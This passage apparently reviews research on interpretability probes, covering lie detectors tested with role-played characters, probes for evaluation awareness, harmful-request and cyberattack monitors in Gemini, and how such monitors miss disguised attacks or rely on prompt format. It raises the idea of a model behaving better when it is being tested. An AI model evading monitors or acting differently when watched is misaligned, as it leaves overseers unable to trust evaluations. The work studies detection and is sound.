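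An unchanged answer can be correct, since a blurred spoon may still be recognisable as a spoon. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, it made fewer errors on the least sensitive fifth (15.0%) than on the most sensitive (25.0%). The probe detected that an image was blurred, not the answer to the question. The results show that the output often does not reflect a change that the encoder represents, but they do not show how often the model lacked or failed to use the evidence it needed.

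### Allowing for the probe's own errors

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many wrong answers occur despite sufficient visual evidence. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, then probed for the correct answer only on questions the model had answered wrongly. They distinguish a representation failure, in which the evidence is missing, from a utilization failure, in which the model encodes the evidence but does not use it successfully.

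Their probe looks for two things, the object and its attribute. Suppose that the correct answer is that a traffic light is red. At each layer of the language model, the method takes the image tokens from the traffic light's region and applies the model's final output step to them, as in the logit lens described earlier. This ranks every word in the vocabulary. The score of an image token is

s = (competing words ranked below "red") / (all competing words)

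where the competing words are the other colours on offer. If "red" outranks nine of ten other colours, the score is 0.9. The method averages the scores over the region, which gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses the numbers from all layers to decide whether evidence for "red" is present.

For the object, a similar score compares "traffic light" with the rest of the vocabulary, and the classifier learns to separate the object's region from the rest of the image. Measuring how strongly the object's name in the question attends to that region worked better. The probe reports evidence only if it detects both the object and the attribute. The best version distinguished correct from incorrect attributes with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

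These image tokens come before the question, and the model computes each token only from those before it, so they cannot contain information from the question. Because the method examines them inside the language model, a positive result also means that the evidence has passed through the projection, which a probe on the encoder cannot show. But evidence that becomes readable only in the last layers may come too late to affect the answer, and in Qwen the evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end.

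The probe found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, let u be the true share of errors with encoded evidence, d the share in which the probe finds none, and n the probability that it finds none when there really is none. Every error without evidence that the probe classifies correctly is part of d, so

d ≥ n(1 − u), and therefore u ≥ 1 − d/n

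Nobody can observe n directly, because nobody knows which images truly lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing after they add 30% noise to the object. This gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They compute an upper bound in the same way from images with blurred surroundings, but the blur hardly improved detection, so that bound is not very informative.

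For LLaVA, d is 15.6%, and the bound of 77.5% implies that the probe found no evidence in about 69% of the noisy images. The calculation is valid only if the probe would do at least as well on clear images that lack the evidence, which Veikherman and colleagues assume but do not test. This assumption may not hold, because noise can hide both the object and its attribute, whereas in a clear image of a table, the activations might favour "wood" because most tables are wooden. If the probe correctly found no evidence in only 40% of such cases, the lower bound would be 61%. Heavier noise raises the bound. At 90% noise, the same formula would give about 83%, although the object would then be mostly unrecognisable.

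Some errors may also be disagreements about labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged detailed annotations into a few categories, so that "diamond shaped" and "octagonal" both became "triangular". The probe could learn this convention from its training data, but the model had no access to it. If the model called a diamond "square", its answer would be marked wrong, and the probe's result could make the error look like unused evidence. Running the probe on the model's wrong answer as well would show how often the activations supported both answers.

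### Is it a routing failure?

Zhang considers the insensitivity results consistent with a routing failure, in which the encoder has the information but the path to the output does not carry it. The evidence also fits several other explanations. The information may arrive in a form that the language model never learned to interpret, as the scarcity of dog breeds in LLaVA's training data suggests. It may also affect the output scores without changing the answer, as in text models whose logit margins have a large offset. Veikherman and colleagues recorded the models' written answers and did not compare the output scores of the options, so their estimates cannot distinguish this case from a blocked path. Finally, the probe may have completed a computation that the model had only begun, or decoded information from image tokens that do not affect the output.

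Even a model that can report a property does not always use it. After Qwen3.5-27B had learned to count coloured blocks, it identified the most common colours only 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. When those counts were entirely correct, it scored 40.8% from the images and 99.4% from the text. The model could evidently compare the counts once it had them, but it did not reliably derive them from the image when a question required them only as an intermediate step.

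Patching could help locate such a fault. Tartaglini and colleagues swapped encoder activations between pairs of charts and checked whether the answer switched too. At the first layer, swapping only the image patches with data points always switched the answer, but at that depth it amounts to swapping the images. In deeper layers it worked less often, because the relevant information had spread to other patches. These swaps show which encoder activations affect the answer, but all came before the suspected handoff. Zhang acknowledges that changing the image does not locate the fault within the model, and suggests patching across the projection as a next step. Researchers would also need to patch successive language layers on questions the model gets wrong, to find where a correct activation first corrects the answer.

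In the most direct test so far, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the question to the object's region at every layer, multiplying its weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports the view that some errors arise because the model makes too little use of the right part of the image. But three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and just under 5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The method also requires someone to mark the object first, and it strengthens everything in that region, not only the attribute that the probe detected. A further test would be to erase that attribute from the image tokens before increasing attention, which should eliminate the extra corrections if they depend on it.

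## Detectors of lying, hallucination and harm under changed conditions

A probe can score perfectly by recognising which benchmark a question came from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. The study used 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, drawn from three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, which requires applying logical rules; ARC-Challenge for induction, a set of science questions; and αNLI for abduction, where the model chooses the better explanation of two observations. At layer 32 of the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

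But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe for identifying the benchmark had the same labels and also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in subject and wording, and αNLI offers two possible answers while the others offer four. The reasoning probe could have used any of these differences without detecting anything about reasoning.

### Subtracting the format

Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the differences by residualizing the activations. They fitted a linear regression that predicts each activation h from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction ĥ and trained a new probe on what was left:

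r = h − ĥ

Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from the format.

The result does not support so strong a conclusion, because each label corresponds to exactly one source benchmark. A regression on the source predicts roughly the average activation for that source, and subtracting this prediction gives all three groups nearly the same average. When equally large groups have the same average, the best linear probe has weights of zero and performs at chance. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B did represent each kind of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length. They also showed that the number of options is not the only cue, since the probe was still nearly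 perfect when they repeated the original test without αNLI, so that every question had four options.

They next tested whether the separation affects the model's answers. They took the difference between the average activations for two kinds of reasoning and added it at layer 32 while the model retried questions it had got wrong. It answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. This is weak evidence against an effect, since the test used at most 15 questions. The test also counted only corrected answers, so it would miss a change in reasoning that didn't correct any. A better test would use questions that share a format and differ only in the reasoning they require.

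### Probes that flag harmful requests

Safety researchers often train probes on harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, which creates the same confound. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on the last activation of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

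The probes did far worse on new collections. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca, a harmless collection of instructions, and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. A badly placed threshold cannot explain all of this. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless collection, but none in HarmBench. If it had scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, it should have flagged them more often at any threshold.

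Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes seem to have learned the phrasing typical of the harmful collections. However, they had also classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections as harmless, so they may have accepted the rephrased prompts only because they treat any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless. Testing them on rephrased harmful prompts would show whether they can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts when the phrasing is unfamiliar.

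Individual words also triggered false alarms in the probes. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections. Word counts are therefore enough to separate those collections, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on them.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate, even on HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to extract this understanding. But the probes used activations recorded without that question, and a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked.

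### Lie detectors and role-play

A lie detector has to distinguish false statements from features that often accompany them. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several probes for deception by language models. For one, they paired the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe on the activations for the statement. Only the instruction differs between the honest and dishonest examples, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. For another, they used stories in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

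Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested these and other earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), using models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They asked each character about 100 yes-or-no questions, then asked the model the same questions in its normal role as a helpful assistant. They kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly. The final dataset has 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

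The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is broad enough to include a model playing a flat-earther, which may not be trying to deceive anyone. They chose it because a false statement can harm a user regardless of why the model made it.

In the first version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so all the false answers came after a character prompt and all the true ones after the assistant prompt. A probe could again succeed by identifying the prompt. In the second version, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answers after the character prompt, so a probe had to distinguish the answers themselves.

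Three further tests reversed a relationship that usually holds between truth and something else:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contained examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief:** The model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but might not say so.
- **Compliance:** The correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply was either "(13)" or "[11]".

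The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training examples for the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
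| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe's mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 with the original prompts. When both answers followed the same character prompt, scores fell below chance for the two probes in the table whose training examples differed in an explicit instruction to be honest or deceptive. The score of the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt barely changed. This suggests that much of the original success came from detecting the prompt.

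Almost every earlier probe scored below chance on the compliance test, including those that had done well with the characters. The exception was a probe built from a model's yes and no answers to "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief. Models normally follow instructions and tell the truth at the same time, so a probe can fit ordinary training examples without separating the two.

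Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe with added examples that break this link. Some of the training data were ordinary true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical elements. For the rest, the researchers instructed the model to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, inserted both answers, and labelled each by whether it was true. The false answer followed the instruction, and the model assigned it more than 99% of the probability. A probe that relied only on compliance or likelihood could not fit both kinds of example.

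Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the perfect scores on compliance and likelihood are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The result on the characters is better evidence, since none of them were in the probe's training data. The probe's AUC on that test was at least 0.900 for all three models, in both versions. The closest earlier probe was trained on true and false statements in a chat, but without the examples that included an instruction to answer wrongly. It scored 0.885 where the new probe scored 0.976. The new probe's training data also included a third topic, so those examples may not explain the whole difference.

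Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the low score. The tests also covered only single questions, whereas models may drift into a character over a long conversation.

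### One concept, 36 wordings

Researchers also use probes to test whether a model registers that someone is evaluating it. This matters because a model that behaves better during tests would make the tests misleading. The usual method takes the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracts the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. The difference is a direction in activation space, and its score is

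max over layers of |AUC − 0.5|

on a separate set of labelled prompts. One published study found that this score rises with model size, and another found the opposite.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that prompt wording can determine whether the score rises or falls with model size. He wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks, and tested them on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When he paired one announcement with each of three descriptions of ordinary use, the correlations between score and model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive for 21 and negative for 15.

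A correlation across four models could easily be noise, so Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the test prompts. The trend for each wording was similar in both halves, with a reliability of 0.874. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also had both positive and negative correlations. Most correlations were positive in every family, though, reaching 83% in one, so model size may still have an effect that does not depend on the wording.

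The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while the average for different wordings was 0.3749. Directions from different wordings should have been much closer if they measured the same internal sense of being tested.

To compare models, a researcher needs their ranking to stay stable when someone else chooses the wording and the test prompts. Noël measures this with a reliability coefficient from psychology:

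reliability = M / (M + W/k + T/n + E/(kn))

The variance comes from differences between models, wordings that affect models differently, test prompts that affect models differently, and a remainder. The researcher averages over wordings and sets of test prompts. With one wording and one set of test prompts, the reliability was 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, because the variance from wordings was 13.4 times as large as the variance from test prompts. These numbers come from four fairly small models, and the reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, far below the conventional target of 0.80.

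The labelled prompts have a format confound of their own. The "evaluation" examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" examples are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also scored directions with no consistent meaning by randomly reversing the contrast in each pair of training prompts:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

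Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in a pair. These random directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for the same models. High scores are easier to reach because the scoring formula selects the best layer and counts a reversed ranking as a success. The baseline for a published score should therefore be the score of such random directions, not zero.

The positive trend with model size in one of the two earlier studies remained after the correction, falling only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted an estimate of what choosing the best layer adds. He tested the measuring method, so his experiments leave open whether models represent that they are being evaluated.

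### Why "hallucination neurons" are not unique

Some researchers claim to have located a behaviour in a few individual neurons, each a single number within a layer. Gao and colleagues (2025) made this claim about hallucination, meaning false or unsupported answers, and called the neurons H-neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma.

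In one study, researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. For each answer, they calculated how much each of 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output. They then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σ|wᵢ| to the loss and so sets most weights to exactly zero. In Gemma 3, the probe kept between 4 and 10 neurons. It detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. Leaving out questions with mixed answers probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

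An L1 penalty can select an arbitrary neuron from a group that carries the same information. Suppose that two neurons always have the same value x. Their contribution to the probe's score is

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

so the predictions depend only on the sum of the weights. If the best sum is 2, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2λ. Nothing in the training favours one neuron over the other. With two nearly identical neurons, small accidents in the data decide which one the probe keeps. An L2 penalty, λ Σwᵢ², costs 4λ for the first two solutions and 2λ for the third, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

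The selected neurons in Gemma 3 fit this description. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data. On average, two of these selections shared 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either one. An L2 probe ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons among its own top choices.

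No neuron was selected on all three datasets, yet every probe did better than chance on the other two. The trivia probe reached an AUC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. The signal for wrong answers is therefore more general than any one list of neurons, and a detector that uses one list could use another and work about as well.

Cavus and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons to see whether they affect the answers. On trivia, Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selected ones. The significance test compared the result with the unaltered model, not with the random-neuron control. Doubling the selected neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If these neurons caused hallucinations,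 switching them off might be expected to improve the answers, but the marking counted refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model could have scored lower while hallucinating less. The results show a small effect on accuracy but do not establish that a change in hallucination caused it.

### Probes in a deployed system

The practical test of a detector in use is its error rate on the requests it will receive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the ones Google now runs in Gemini. An attack can be hidden anywhere in a prompt of up to a million tokens, but training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and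 still work on long ones.

The usual linear probe averages its score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

A probe that averages its scores across all the tokens in a prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. If 90 tokens out of 900,000 describe an attack, they make up only a ten-thousandth of the average. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead solves this problem but can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt offers many chances for a high score. For further tests, the researchers selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

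| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

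Harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, are the kind of prompt that misled Wang and colleagues' probes. The Gemini researchers included such questions when training their probes, and the selected probe raised fewer false alarms on them than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked to classify them. This suggests that better training data can reduce probes' reliance on trigger words, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

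Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. On short prompts, the selected probe missed 8.6% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, it would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. The researchers therefore used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, but the margins of error were wide. Running the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model.

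These are good reasons to use a probe, but we learn little from them about how Gemini processes a harmful request. The researchers chose designs by their classification errors, which do not show whether Gemini uses the information a probe detects. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 designs, and one performed about as well as the selected probe. A detector can be useful even if it relies on a confound, as long as the confound also holds for the requests the detector receives.

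Attackers can deliberately break such a correlation. The disguised attacks in the table are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story, and the selected probe missed more than 40% of them. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Training can also make a model's activations less readable to probes, so developers need to retest a detector whenever they update the model.

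## Removing or replacing what a probe finds

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by changing activations while the network runs and measuring the effect on its output. They may remove a property, change its value, or copy in an activation from a different input.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They reasoned that if BERT relies on a property, its predictions should get worse when that property is missing from its activations.

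They first trained a linear probe for the property. If the property has two values, the probe reads the activation h along a single direction w, so they subtracted the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

This probe can no longer distinguish any two inputs, because w·h′ is always zero. But a new probe may still find the property along another direction. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

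Removing many directions could harm BERT whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for the last layer. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and BERT got 94% of them right before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
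|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases about 25 points more accurately than guessing would, but removing this information did no harm.

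Elazar and colleagues also report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance, measured by the effect of removal, across the six properties (p = 0.871). But six properties are few, and the result depends on how the probe is scored. For names, always guessing the most common label is already 86.1% accurate. If we count only each probe's improvement over this kind of guessing, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is about 0.77. The phrase results are a sound counterexample, but the table is weak evidence that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated in general.

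The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations did almost as much damage as removing the ones the probes had found. With each word hidden from BERT, as in its original training, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7%.

When words were hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Most of the loss was on short function words. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a".

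Another control tests whether the removal took away only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each altered activation and retrained the word-prediction step. On visible words, accuracy recovered to 97.3% with the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% with grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information too. The control is lenient because attaching labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

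### How removal damages other features

Random directions are a weak control for confounds, because they seldom line up with the correlated features that a probe may have picked up.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a linear probe can use other features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest example. Ordinary probes approach the same solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

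For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, one for a person's gender and one for their profession, and the network predicts the profession from the second number alone.

| Person | Activation | After one removal |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, lawyer | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, teacher | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man, teacher | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, lawyer | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the first number always gets the gender right, and the nearest people are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers is also always right, but the nearest people are √2 ≈ 1.41 away, so training favors it. Profession does not help predict gender, since half the women and half the men are lawyers. For this to happen, profession only has to agree with gender for the two people nearest the boundary.

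Removing the probe's direction erases the profession of two people and leaves the gender of the other two readable. A second probe would find gender along the remaining line, and removing that direction would set all four activations to zero. The network's accuracy on professions would then drop sharply even though it never used gender, so a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it did.

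Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained networks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to detect contradictions in MultiNLI, using training examples in which the presence of negation words such as "never" did not vary. Relying on negation could not have helped the classifier during training, so removing negation should not have affected its accuracy. But accuracy fell to chance after enough rounds of INLP, except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for the removal. In tests on two collections of tweets, removing other properties reduced accuracy to below 60%.

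Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On artificial text where sentence length was the unwanted property, Kumar and colleagues stopped when accuracy first dropped. In one case, changing the length then shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. They also found that adversarial removal could make a classifier start using the unwanted property when it had not been using it before.

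These experiments do not refute every result from amnesic probing. In the example with lawyers and teachers, giving the network the correct gender would not restore its accuracy on professions. In BERT, giving back the part of speech did restore accuracy on words, so damage to unrelated features is a less likely explanation there. The removal could still have damaged a feature that the retrained step was able to reconstruct from the label.

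### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used two criteria to measure how well an intervention does what researchers intend. Completeness is how fully it changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" in a different sense for control tasks.

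Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes to read each property before and after the intervention. If the intervention should turn a singular into a plural,

completeness = 1 − d(P_after, P_goal)

where P_after is the validation probe's probabilities and P_goal gives "plural" a probability of 1. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For a removal, the goal is equal probabilities for all values, and the distance is rescaled so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1. For another property,

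selectivity = 1 − d(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S), so an intervention that does nothing scores poorly despite perfect selectivity.

They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model chooses between "lock" and "locks". The target was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of "keys". The table gives the last-layer results for four of the methods.

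| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replaces the value linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces the value by an adversarial attack on a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of erasing the component they detect. BERT originally chose the right verb in 98.6% of the sentences, but AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most settings. We would expect this drop if BERT uses the number of the subject, because replacing a singular subject with a plural one should make it choose the wrong verb. General damage would more likely have left accuracy near 50%.

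Removal may be more complete than the scores indicate. Every English noun in such a sentence is singular or plural, so no real sentence produces an activation without grammatical number, and the validation probes never trained on one. If a probe assigned a 90% probability to "plural" for every altered activation, its output would contain no information about the original number. Completeness would still be only 0.2, because the target probability is 50%. Canby and colleagues accept that the probes may transfer poorly to altered activations, and think the problem is the idea of erasing a property rather than any particular method.

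No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three of BERT's 12 layers, and attacks on nonlinear probes were best in the first nine. Davies and Khakzar note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that more powerful interventions may change the target more completely but also damage other information, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in the output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) extends these measurements to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. A new method, HDMI, was generally more reliable on these models than AlterRep and the adversarial attacks, though its own developers ran the comparison.

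### Copying activations between images

In patching, researchers record an activation on one input and copy it into the same layer while the network processes another. If the network's answer moves towards the one it gave for the first input, the activation affects the answer. This method does not need a probe to choose a direction.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a 12-layer vision transformer. They had trained it to count up to ten black shapes on an empty background, which it did perfectly. The network has a token for each image patch and a classification token that gathers information from the whole image for the final answer.

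In one pair of images, the first contained objects A and B and the second contained only A. In the early layers, copying B's activation into the second image changed the answer from one to two, as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's activation from the first image had the same effect, even though the second image already contained A. By then, A's activation must have contained something that depended on the rest of the image. Yet linear probes could not read the count accurately from object tokens in these layers.

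In the final layers, probes decoded the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes were also over 90% accurate on the classification token from the middle layers on, but copying that token affected the answer only in the final layers.

The result for the late object tokens is less surprising given the network's design, because nothing in those tokens can affect the answer once the classification token has received everything it needs. Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation for why copying the classification token fails in the middle layers. They suggest that later layers are still adding new information to it from the object tokens.

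The poor probe scores in the middle layers are harder to interpret. Each probe used one randomly chosen object token per image, and the dataset had only 1,000 images, a quarter of them reserved for testing. A count spread over several tokens or encoded nonlinearly would have been hard to find. Huang and Chang confirmed the patching results on 20 pairs of images, all with the same network.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

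A probe's direction can affect the output even if many of its components do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these components in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to be deceptive and asked it to label factual statements "True" or "False". A linear probe on layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

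They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to rewrite each activation. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features twice, first by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each feature lines up with the probe, and then by how sensitive the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

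Tiwari and colleagues then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked high and 1% for random features. Over five repeats with different random seeds, these figures averaged 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27%. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False".

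Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction did affect the output. Removing another set of 16 features, chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, flipped 17.6%. That contribution depends on how active a feature is (fᵢ) as well as how closely it lines up with the probe (w·dᵢ). A feature that lines up with the probe but is seldom active contributes little to the score, and removing it usually changes nothing. The failure therefore comes from ranking features by the probe's weights alone.

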